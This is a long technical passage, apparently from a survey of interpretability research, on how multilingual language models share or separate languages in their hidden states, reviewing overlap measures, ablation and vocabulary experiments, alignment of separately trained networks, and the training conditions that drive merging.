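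Two other measures assess whether the hidden states of different languages occupy the same region. *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) examines whether models internally translate other languages into a dominant one. Earlier work had relied on the logit lens, which reads words off the middle layers (covered in a later section).

Shani and Basirat pooled the hidden states of tokens from all languages at one layer. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. In this smaller space, they described each language by a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with its own centre and spread. They combined these distributions into a mixture model, which gives the probability that a token came from each language. A language's dominance score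 is the average probability it receives for the tokens of all other languages, so a language that served as a hub for the rest should have a high score.

Shani and Basirat tested two models, mGPT and BLOOM, on nine languages. The clouds overlapped most in the middle layers, but the tokens that fitted another language's cloud better than their own were spread over many languages, not concentrated in one. The closest to an exception was in one model, where about a third of Czech and Icelandic tokens fitted the Hindi cloud best. Neither language was in the training data, and it would be surprising if a model processed Czech through Hindi. Shani and Basirat suggest that punctuation in Hindi text or the make-up of the training data might be responsible. Tokens can evidently fit another language's cloud for reasons unrelated to translation.

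The overlap and dominance measures also gave different results for closely related varieties. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) applied the method to 25 city dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. The clouds overlapped far more than those of distinct languages, yet the dominance scores stayed close to 1/26, or 3.8%, the score each variety would get if none attracted the others. Modern Standard Arabic also scored near this level, even though models tend to write it when a user addresses them in dialect, so the variety a model tends to write is a poor guide to how its hidden states are arranged.

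Interlingual local overlap (ILO), which Wilie and colleagues introduced, looks at each point's immediate surroundings instead of fitting clouds. It finds the k nearest neighbours of every hidden state among those of all languages, and combines two numbers for each language:

- The bridge score B is the share of the language's points that have at least τ other languages among their neighbours.
- The reachability score R is the share of the other languages that appear near at least one of its points.

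ILO is the harmonic mean of B and R, 2BR / (B + R), which is high only if both are high. The usual settings are k = 5 and τ = 3. Suppose that 30% of French tokens have three or more other languages among their five neighbours, and that every other language appears somewhere among the neighbours. Then B = 0.3, R = 1 and ILO is about 0.46. With thousands of tokens per language, R is likely to be close to 1, so most of the variation in ILO comes from B.

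ILO uses the whole hidden state, so the score doesn't depend on which directions PCA keeps. But it checks only the neighbours' languages, not their meanings. A cluster of full stops from ten languages counts as sharing just as much as a cluster of words for "bread" from ten languages. A network that assigned every token a random vector would mix ten languages thoroughly and score over 0.95. A high ILO therefore suggests shared meaning only in a network that is known to represent meaning well.

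### Probes for language identity

A language probe is trained to identify the language of a text instead of its content. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the language, but not whether the content has the same direction in every language or a separate one in each. In the six-dimensional example, the probe would be right every time in both solutions, because even the merged one has a coordinate for each language.

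Restricting a probe to part of the hidden state tells researchers more, because it lets them locate the information. Knowing its location proved essential to explaining why the other measures disagree.

### Hidden states in a narrow cone

The hidden states of language models tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose we add a seventh coordinate to the separated solution and set it to 10 for all six words. The similarity of "dog" and "chien" rises from 0 to 100/101, or about 0.99, and the similarity of "dog" and "maison" (house) is also 0.99, although the network represents the words no more alike than before.

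Raw similarities are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average similarity of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to one another than those of random words. The paper proposes subtracting the average similarity of random pairs.

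*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found anisotropy in every language it studied. In English BERT, a single coordinate accounts for much of the effect, but multilingual BERT has no such coordinate, so deleting one or two coordinates would not fix the problem. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that token vectors were closer together on average in multilingual models than in comparable single-language models, so comparing raw similarities across the two kinds of model could make the multilingual ones look more unified than they are.

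Subtracting the mean removes a shift shared by all hidden states, like the seventh coordinate above. It doesn't change a second aspect of anisotropy, the concentration of variance in a few directions. A measure that keeps or favours high-variance directions may then miss nearly everything else in the hidden state.

### Testing the measures against transfer

Holmström and colleagues compared CKA, ANC, ILO and a version of the mixture-model measure on 21 base models, which have only been pretrained. The models ranged from 125 million to 14 billion parameters, with five each from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3. OPT, trained mostly on English, was the baseline. The comparison used 1,012 sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

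The mixture-model measure, λ, is the share of tokens whose representations fit another language's cluster better than their own language's. Unlike Shani and Basirat's dominance score, it captures any overlap between languages, whether or not one language attracts the rest.

They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks and measured its zero-shot transfer from English to up to nine other languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a text. A model's transfer score is its average over the five tasks. The table shows six of the models. It gives the highest value in any layer for λ and ILO, and the average over layers and language pairs for CKA and ANC. The last column gives the number of directions needed to cover 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages mix most.

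| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

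Holmström and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model show concentrated sharing, with high λ and ILO and almost all the variance in two directions. XGLM shows distributed sharing, with high ILO but λ near zero and the variance spread over hundreds or thousands of directions. OPT shows minimal sharing.

The measures conflict most for XGLM. XGLM-4.5B shares as little between languages as OPT-6.7B when measured by λ, but it transfers much better, and its ILO is slightly higher than BLOOM-7.1B's.

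Language probes explained the discrepancy. On the full hidden state, they identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model, so no model had discarded this information. Holmström and colleagues then trained one probe on the high-variance directions that PCA keeps for calculating λ, and another on the directions it removes. In the layers with high λ, the probe on the kept directions did no better than chance, while the probe on the removed directions was 96% to 99% accurate.

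This also explains the size of the highest scores. If two directions contain no information about which of ten languages a token is in, the token's own language will fit best only about one time in ten, and λ will be around 0.9, as it was for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3. In XGLM, the directions that PCA kept encoded the language, so the clouds stayed apart and λ was close to zero. The measure therefore depended on where the network encoded the language rather than on whether it represented content alike across languages.

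The comparison with transfer used rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Allowing for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 |

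Model families differ in their training data and architecture, which could produce a correlation between sharing and transfer even if the two aren't directly linked. Holmström and colleagues therefore shuffled the transfer scores within each family 10,000 times to see how often a correlation at least as strong would arise by chance. Only ILO passed this test (p = 0.014), and they recommend it as the main measure, reported alongside anisotropy figures.

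Even ILO did not predict transfer among the five XGLM models, where the correlation between the two was −0.10. XGLM-7.5B had the lowest ILO, at 0.24, but the best transfer score, at 0.60. Five models are too few to settle much, but ILO clearly can't reliably predict how well a single model will transfer.

Across the 21 models, CKA showed no association with transfer, and its values all lay between 0.58 and 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the cone, which they say raises CKA everywhere. That explanation fits poorly with their formula, which subtracts the mean of every column and so removes any common shift. CKA's invariance to rotation and the weight it gives to high-variance directions seem more likely causes.

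CKA is a poor way to rank models, but it did better at comparing languages within one model. For each model, Holmström and colleagues checked whether transfer was better to languages with higher CKA to English. The median correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.77 for ANC with English and 0.68 for ILO. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied transfer from examples placed in the prompt, without fine-tuning. CKA between the source and target languages tracked this transfer much more closely than linguistic similarity did. CKA may therefore still help researchers learn which languages a given model connects best.

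Other comparisons don't identify the same measure as best. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found that no measure was consistently best, though ANC ranked first in more settings than any other.

Holmström and colleagues use transfer to check the measures but do not treat it as the truth about sharing. Transfer also depends on the task format, on shared vocabulary and on how much of the target language the model has seen. Diverse training data could improve both sharing and transfer without one causing the other. They also point out that ILO may do well partly because, like transfer, it depends on languages mixing locally, although the same could be said of λ, which did much worse. All ten languages have plenty of text, so it is unknown whether the ranking of measures holds for languages with little text.

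For small languages, a probe may work so poorly that weak transfer comes from the probe and not from the network. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found that its probes became less accurate as languages became more different (a correlation of −0.74) and were at chance in four of seventeen languages. In the same study, treating every pair of languages as independent evidence would also have made a null result look strong (p = 0.0006).

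### Whether the network uses what it shares

None of these measures can show that a network uses the structure its languages share. A network's hidden states could contain both solutions from the six-dimensional example side by side, in twelve coordinates. ANC would detect the shared concept coordinates, and a probe trained on English could use them to classify French words. But if the later layers had zero weights for the shared half and used only the separated half, erasing the shared coordinates would not change any prediction.

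A correlation with transfer doesn't close this gap, because it compares whole models or languages and doesn't isolate the shared directions. Wilie and colleagues came somewhat closer by changing how they trained a model. Fine-tuning it on maths problems in one language lowered ILO, starting in the early layers, and made the model worse in other languages. Freezing the early layers during fine-tuning kept ILO near its original level and improved performance in other languages. But freezing also preserves everything else in those layers, so the benefit may not have come from the overlap. A direct test has to change the shared directions themselves and observe the output, as the interventions in the section on features and circuits do.

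## What sharing the weights contributes

A multilingual model may represent two languages alike because they share its weights, or because they describe much the same world, which might be enough on its own to produce similar representations. Researchers have tried to separate these influences in two ways. Some train bilingual models without certain shared parts and measure how much transfer is lost. Others train a separate network on each language and measure how similar the networks' representations are. The classic results date from 2019 and 2020 and come from models like BERT, which fill in masked words. Experiments on models that predict the next token have since confirmed some of these results and contradicted others.

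### Removing common parts

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained small eight-layer models on English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese). They removed different shared parts in each version, fine-tuned it on English examples and tested it in the other language. The table shows each version's accuracy at predicting whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%.

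| What the two languages had in common | French | Russian | Chinese | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% | – |
| Everything except tokens | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% | −1.1 |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | 72.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% | −4.5 |
| All but the bottom three layers | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% | −3.4 |
| All but the bottom six layers | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% | −22.6 |
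| Only the top two layers | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% | −29.6 |

Pires and colleagues had suggested that tokens shared by several languages pull the words around them into a common space. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a language prefix to every word, so that "Paris" became one token in English text and another in French. Accuracy fell by only about a point. Adding shared tokens did help, though. Replacing some of the training words with dictionary translations raised accuracy in Chinese from 68.3% to 72.1%.

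Giving each language its own embeddings hurt performance more than the prefixes did, although both changes leave the languages without common tokens. These models also use the embeddings as the output layer, so with separate embeddings the network no longer had to choose between English and French words when it filled a gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that a common output layer helps to connect the languages. It may not account for the whole difference, because they made two other changes at the same time. They gave each language its own position embeddings, which mark where a token stands in the text, and they stopped using words from the other language as the random replacements for some tokens in masked training.

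Separating layers did the most damage, and it hurt distant languages more. When only the top two layers were shared, performance was near chance on Russian and Chinese but well above it on French. Part of this drop may come from the fine-tuning, which changed only the shared layers and so left the model two layers in which to learn the task. Even so, the result suggests that sharing Transformer layers is the most important factor. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network's representations of different languages already have similar shapes, so the network can save capacity by aligning them.

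K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, used an invented language to reach the same conclusion about vocabulary. They shifted the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant. The result, "Fake-English", has the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any real language. They trained 12-layer bilingual models with either English or Fake-English as one of the two languages. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered transfer to Spanish from 72.3% to 70.9%, to Russian from 66.4% to 65.7% and to Hindi from 60.1% to 59.6%. Transfer was almost perfect in a model trained on English and Fake-English together. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, it scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English.

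Scrambling the word order during pretraining was far more harmful. With the most scrambling, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish, from 65.7% to 53.6% in Russian and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. In a name-finding task, the Hindi score fell from 62.9 to 2.9 out of 100. K and colleagues conclude that similar structure matters more than similar words. But some of the loss may have nothing to do with transfer, because they left the fine-tuning and test text in its normal order, and a network pretrained on scrambled sentences would probably understand normal ones less well in any language. Word frequencies alone were useless. Models whose Spanish, Hindi or Russian text was made of words drawn at random, with the right frequencies, scored between 34% and 36%.

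The gap between Fake-English and Russian scores also narrowed when K and colleagues added layers while keeping the total number of parameters roughly constant. With one layer, the model scored 66.6% in Fake-English and 45.0% in Russian, a gap of 21.6 points. The gap was 13.3 points with 12 layers and 11.3 with 24. The number of attention heads had no clear effect, since the gap was 14.2 points with one head and 13.3 with twelve.

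One result from K and colleagues suggests that transfer can be good even when the connection between the languages is rather weak. Each example in the task is a pair of sentences, normally in the same language. When the researchers put the first sentence in Fake-English and the second in Hindi, accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 59.6% when both were in Hindi and 79.3% when both were in Fake-English. If the network represented both languages the same way, a mixed pair should be no harder than a pair in the weaker language. K and colleagues suspect that the model partly solves the task by matching words or phrases between the two sentences, which it could do within Spanish or within Hindi without connecting a Hindi word to an English one.

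Shared weights also need enough training text to be useful. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT models on 15 languages and compared them with GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. With a million sentences per language, BERT was much better at placing words near their translations. With 200,000 sentences per language, it was worse than the older methods for every language they paired with English.

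### Vocabulary in next-token models

The finding that vocabulary hardly matters has not held up in models that predict the next token. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 bilingual models, each with 12 layers, on English and one of six other languages. They split words into tokens the same way throughout and varied only which tokens the two languages shared. The languages shared either all the tokens that occurred in both languages' text, only the half of those with the most similar meanings in the two languages, only the half with the least similar meanings, or none. The table gives accuracy on the same sentence task after fine-tuning in English.

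| Language | All common tokens | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, transfer nearly disappeared. Accuracy in English stayed between 75.7% and 78.1%, so these models had learned the task but could not perform it in the other language. Shared tokens with similar meanings were especially valuable for Arabic, though they made up only about a tenth of the training text. Many of them were English words inside Arabic sentences. Even false friends, which look the same but mean different things, led to much better transfer than having no shared tokens.

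Kallini and colleagues did not test why their result differs so sharply from the 2019 results. The training task is an obvious possible cause, because the older models filled gaps using the text on both sides, while the newer models could use only the text before. The studies also differ in their data, tokenizers and length of training.

The same problem appears when researchers test what a model knows. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote them into the training text of bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. For questions in language A, they then fitted the equation

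accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

where N_A and N_B are the number of times that the model met the fact in each language. Their score is 100·β_B/β_A, which is the value of meeting a fact in language B as a percentage of the value of meeting it in A. They average the scores for the two directions. If each appearance in Arabic improved English answers a tenth as much as an appearance in English did, the score from Arabic to English would be 10%.

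In a model with 360 million parameters, the actual score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. Learning a fact in one language therefore barely helped in the other.

Arabic and English differ in many ways besides their tokens, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens, much like English and Fake-English. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) calls such copies cloned languages and treats transfer between them as an upper limit for real languages with separate vocabularies, since the copies have the same grammar and meanings. The score was −2.6%, which is within noise of zero, and it stayed near zero in a model with 7 billion parameters. Training both copies on identical text did not help either.

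The embeddings of the two copies had similar geometry, and a linear map could mostly align them. Without this map, however, a token's embedding was not close to that of its counterpart in the other copy. Training can therefore produce something like the separated solution from the six-dimensional example, even for two copies of the same language.

Gaber and colleagues then made part of each token's embedding identical to its twin's in the other copy. The score was 8.6% when twins shared 20% of the embedding and 82.7% when they shared 50%. When twins only started with identical embeddings and could then diverge, it was 78.6%. For real languages, the researchers replaced each Arabic word in the text with an English counterpart from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens. This raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%, still far from full sharing. Grammar and the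 many words without an exact counterpart presumably account for some of the remaining gap.

These results don't imply that giving each language more vocabulary always improves transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models, each on one or two of five languages. Their tokenizers all had 64,000 entries but covered 419, 20, five or two languages, so the share left for German or Arabic varied greatly. They measured alignment as the proportion of sentences whose hidden state was closer, by cosine similarity, to that of their translation than to that of any other sentence.

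English and its partner language aligned earlier in the network when they had a larger share of the tokenizer's vocabulary. For English and German, alignment first reached 90% in layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and in layer 10 with the two-language one. In the later layers, alignment was high with both the 419-language and five-language tokenizers.

von Rad and colleagues measured transfer by whether adding a second language improved the model's predictions in the first. With L for the prediction error in a language, and the same amount of text in that language for both models, the benefit is

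(L_monolingual − L_bilingual) / L_monolingual

Adding English to another language's training text made predictions in that language 0.55% worse on average. French gained the most, while Arabic and Chinese got worse, and this order was the same with all four tokenizers. Switching tokenizers moved the average by less than half a percentage point. The languages' representations had become more alike in the early layers, but the languages didn't help each other more. This measure of transfer covers general prediction, and a fine-tuned task might have benefited more.

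The newer experiments changed the vocabulary but kept the layers shared, so they do not test the other main finding of 2019. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) comes closest to doing so. In trained models, it sets to zero the parameters that are important either for all three languages studied or for only one, and finds that removing the language-specific ones does more selective damage. But this shows how a network trained with shared layers works, and one trained without them might have learned to work differently.

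### Networks trained separately

Researchers often map the coordinates of one separately trained network to those of another with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the best rotation between the two spaces. Let X contain an English network's hidden states for some sentences, one per row, and let Y contain a French network's hidden states for their translations. The method looks for the matrix W that makes

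‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

as small as possible. The condition allows W to rotate or mirror the space but not to stretch it, so all lengths and angles within the English data stay the same. To find W, the researcher uses a singular value decomposition to write XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal. The answer is W = UVᵀ.

In the separated solution of the six-dimensional example, a W that swaps coordinates 1–3 with coordinates 4–6 turns every English word vector into the French one for the same concept. Real data never fit this exactly, and a rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 295,000 parameters, enough to match quite a few pairs by chance. A good fit is therefore evidence only if it holds for words or sentences that weren't used to find the rotation.

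Wu and colleagues applied the method to separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. After rotation, the models' word embeddings were slightly better at finding translations than those of fastText, a standard set of word vectors. The researchers also trained layers for parsing and for finding names on top of the English model's lower layers, then used rotation to apply those layers to other languages. For Chinese, they ran the text through the Chinese model's lower layers, rotated the result into the English space and passed it to the English task layers. This worked fairly well, even though the two models shared no weights. A bilingual model usually did better, especially at finding names, but not at parsing French.

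They also compared networks using CKA, the measure of similar geometry described in the previous section. Bilingual models had only slightly more similar geometry across languages than separate models did, and the difference was smaller for more distant languages. But CKA would not detect whether the joint model placed both languages in the same coordinates, so joint training may still contribute more than this result suggests for a pair like English and Chinese.

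*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* repeats the comparison on next-token models for nine languages, which make 36 pairs. Most of the models come from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models' vectors using about 4,000 sentences and their translations. With it, they found the right translation among roughly a thousand candidates for 88.7% of new sentences, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, brought the vectors closer together on average but gave fewer correct translations (about 81%).

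The similarity appears in more than one family of models. Among five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, the average CKA was 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the translations. Contamination with English text is unlikely to explain this, since at most 0.1% of the text for the main non-English models was in English. Languages with similar grammar aligned better, and the correlation between grammatical distance and CKA was −0.64.

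The study also tested whether one network could use another's hidden states. The researchers gave the German model a prompt about the capital of one country and replaced its hidden states at the country's name with rotated ones from the English model, taken from a prompt about a different country. The German model then assigned a higher probability to the other country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about half for random vectors with similar statistics and 98% for hidden states from the German model itself. The rotated English states also worked in more than half of the cases for four other languages, including Japanese and Chinese. The researchers had fitted the rotation on whole sentences, not on country names or capitals, so it also works for patterns it was not fitted to. However, the model might not have named the other capital even when its probability was higher, and the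 researchers checked only the first token of the answer.

If English and French have similar geometry in a multilingual model, the shared weights may not be the reason. These experiments suggest that separate English and French networks would show much of the same similarity, because it comes from the languages themselves and from what people write about in them. Joint training can add a common set of coordinates, as in the multilingual model in which Del and Fishel matched translations by cosine similarity without any rotation.

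### The wider convergence hypothesis

The results for separate networks fit the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a common statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. Networks trained on different languages would then be a special case.

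Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that the usual similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when the representations have no more in common. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which items belong together and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, disappeared. Which items were neighbours still matched across networks, but the distances between them did not. They therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are neighbours.

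In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can make the convergence disappear. Researchers often report the highest similarity across all layers, and correcting this maximum can remove the trend in CKA. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that the original argument uses evidence about overlapping neighbours to support a broader claim about whole representations.

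The dispute is mainly about whether networks grow more alike as they become larger and more capable, so it has limited bearing on the comparisons between languages. The gap between matching and shuffled sentences can't come from network size, because the same two networks produce both scores. The Goldfish models also became more similar across languages when their training text grew from 100 to 1,000 megabytes and their architecture stayed the same. A single rotation has to work for the whole space at once, so its success suggests more than agreement among close neighbours, though it removed only about 70% of the squared distance between the two networks' hidden states.

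### How a second language changes English

Networks trained on one language can also serve as a baseline for measuring how joint training affects that language. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied whether learning another language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 next-token models with 310 million parameters each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others each learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

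For each pair of an English-only and a bilingual model, they used 3,000 common English words to fit a Procrustes rotation. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English words and phrases along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individualism versus collectivism. For instance, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model does. The difference along one contrast is

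D = average of |x·u − x′·u′| over the 1,000 concepts

Here x and x′ are a concept's vectors in the two models after rotation, and u and u′ are unit vectors pointing from one end of the contrast to the other in each model.

Two English-only models with different random starting points also differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average difference between such runs. They also had to rule out that a bilingual model differs only because it sees less English or trains for longer. A single comparison can't match both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so they matched each in a separate comparison, using the same English documents for both models and then different ones.

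| What the models had in equal amounts | English documents | Difference between English-only runs | Median extra difference in bilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| English text | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

In all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four set-ups), the bilingual model differed by more than the English-only average. The extra difference was nearly zero in the embeddings, largest in the middle layers on average, and smaller again towards the output. The researchers fitted a new rotation for each layer, so the rise in the middle isn't an artefact of applying one layer's rotation to another.

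The effect is real but modest, at 7% to 17% of the ordinary difference between two English-only runs. The 32 out of 32 result is also weaker statistical evidence than it appears. The average for English-only runs comes from three pairs of models at each training length, and if it were low by chance, the effect would look larger in every comparison that uses it. Each combination of English and another language also had only one run per condition.

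The contrasts were meant to capture cultural associations, but plain physical words, such as names of body parts, shifted at least as much (0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts). The second language therefore seems to change English representations in general, not just culturally loaded ones. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the changes affect what the models write.

The experiment also does not identify the cause of the changes. The meanings of words in the second language may influence those of English words. Alternatively, English may just have less room in the network, which would happen even if the two languages were completely separate inside it. The direction of the changes could help distinguish these explanations, since a lack of room should affect English in much the same way whatever the second language is. Some concepts did move towards opposite ends of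 a contrast depending on the second language, but with so few runs, this could also be due to chance.

On either explanation, a multilingual model doesn't contain a complete one-language model for each language. The English it learns differs slightly from what the same network would have learned from English text alone, so a researcher who finds an English representation in a multilingual model can't assume that an English-only model has the same one, or vice versa.

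## When training merges languages and when it keeps them apart

Whether a multilingual network merges its languages or keeps them separate depends heavily on the training text. Small models often keep languages apart even when merging would clearly improve their predictions, so the usual explanation for merging, that it saves space, is incomplete.

### The capacity argument

Suppose a network has to represent 10,000 concepts in ten languages and uses one coordinate for each thing it distinguishes. Representing the concepts separately in each language takes 100,000 coordinates, while sharing them across languages takes 10,010, one for each concept and one for each language. Sharing facts and grammatical rules that hold in several languages reduces the number in a similar way. If the network has limited capacity, merging frees weights for other purposes, which lowers its prediction error.

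In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) build on this argument. They expect a network to store each language separately at first, then replace these separate representations with shared ones once it runs out of capacity. Capacity does limit models in practice. For example, Conneau and colleagues found that enlarging a 30-language model made it perform as well as a 7-language one.

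However, training changes the weights in small steps, each reducing the error a little. These steps can fail to reach a merged solution even when it would be more efficient overall.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested the argument directly. They created cloned languages like those in the previous section by giving models up to eight copies of one English vocabulary and encoding each text in one of the copies. At all six model sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, models trained with more copies finished with higher error. At one point in training, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many steps with eight copies as with one to reach the same error. If it had merged the copies, the difference should have been small.

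Training from a random start did not reach a merged solution, although one existed. When Howe and Wingate started all copies of a token with the same embedding and then let them diverge, the model learned as fast as with a single vocabulary. They also trained a model on one vocabulary, duplicated its embeddings and output weights, and recovered the original error within 2% of the original training steps.

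Howe and Wingate added translations to the training data, as examples that repeated the same text in a second copy of the vocabulary. A 15-million-parameter model soon predicted the second half of these examples almost perfectly, but its error on ordinary text hardly changed for most numbers of copies and fell only with eight. They also tried an extra training task that makes the middle-layer states for the same text more similar across copies. This removed about 83% of the extra error with six or eight copies, 26% with four, and none with two.

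This fits a weaker version of the capacity argument, in which duplication has to become very wasteful before training removes it. Howe and Wingate don't explain the pattern themselves, and they ran most set-ups only once. Their copies are also harder to connect than real languages, which usually share some tokens. But Howe and Wingate got a similar result with English and Chinese Wikipedia, where models of 87 to 620 million parameters did only slightly better with an ordinary vocabulary than with two separate ones. These models trained only briefly, so larger or longer-trained ones may well merge more.

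The proportions of the languages also affect how much training merges them. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, models trained on equal amounts of two cloned languages showed little transfer between them. With unequal amounts, the two languages' representations became more alike and performance improved. The link between similar representations and better performance was less clear for English and French.

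### Facts in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the properties of training text that determine whether a model merges languages or keeps them apart. They trained Transformers of about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people, giving the city and year of each person's birth and death.

Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, usually five for each type of fact. Blum and colleagues illustrate the templates with real languages, as in "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin". Only names, cities and years were the same in both languages. The training text included some facts in both languages and the rest in only one. For facts stated in only one language, they tested whether a model could complete an unused template in that language and whether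 it could complete the other language's templates.

All the models were more than 99% accurate when tested on facts in the language the training data stated them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. This cross-language accuracy rose with the share of facts stated in both languages, which the researchers varied from 0% to 30% while keeping the dataset the same size.

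They then compared two models during training. The one with 30% of its facts in both languages eventually recalled every fact across languages, while the one with 8% did not. Early in training, the second model went through a phase when its hidden states were more alike for different facts in the same language than for the same fact in different languages. They saw this phase in dozens of other models that later transferred poorly.

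### The language unification score

To measure this separation, Blum and colleagues defined a language unification score:

U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X contains the hidden states for sentences that state a given fact in one language, and Y contains those for sentences that state it in the other. For each sentence, the researchers take the hidden states at the token just before the answer and join those from all layers into one vector. The function sim is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. If paraphrases within a language have an average similarity of 0.8 and translations have an average of 0.6, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that translations are as similar as paraphrases.

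Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. A second version, which compares how each example would change the weights (its gradient), correlated at 0.94. Both versions use only training examples. The researchers repeatedly drew a third of 110 runs and picked the run with the highest score. These picks were about as good as those made using a small cross-language test.

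Part of the correlation probably comes from a common cause, since models with more facts in both languages had higher scores and better recall. The score can also be misleading on its own. A randomly initialised network scores about 1, because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages. Blum and colleagues therefore multiply the score by accuracy within a language to choose between checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training).

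The narrow cone described in the section on measurement can also push the score close to 1 even when the languages are separate. The score worked well for small models trained in nearly the same way, but it could be unreliable for comparing different model families.

### When the language is a clue to the answer

Blum and colleagues attribute separation to how much the text's language reveals about the answer (informativeness) and how easily the network can recognise that language (extractability).

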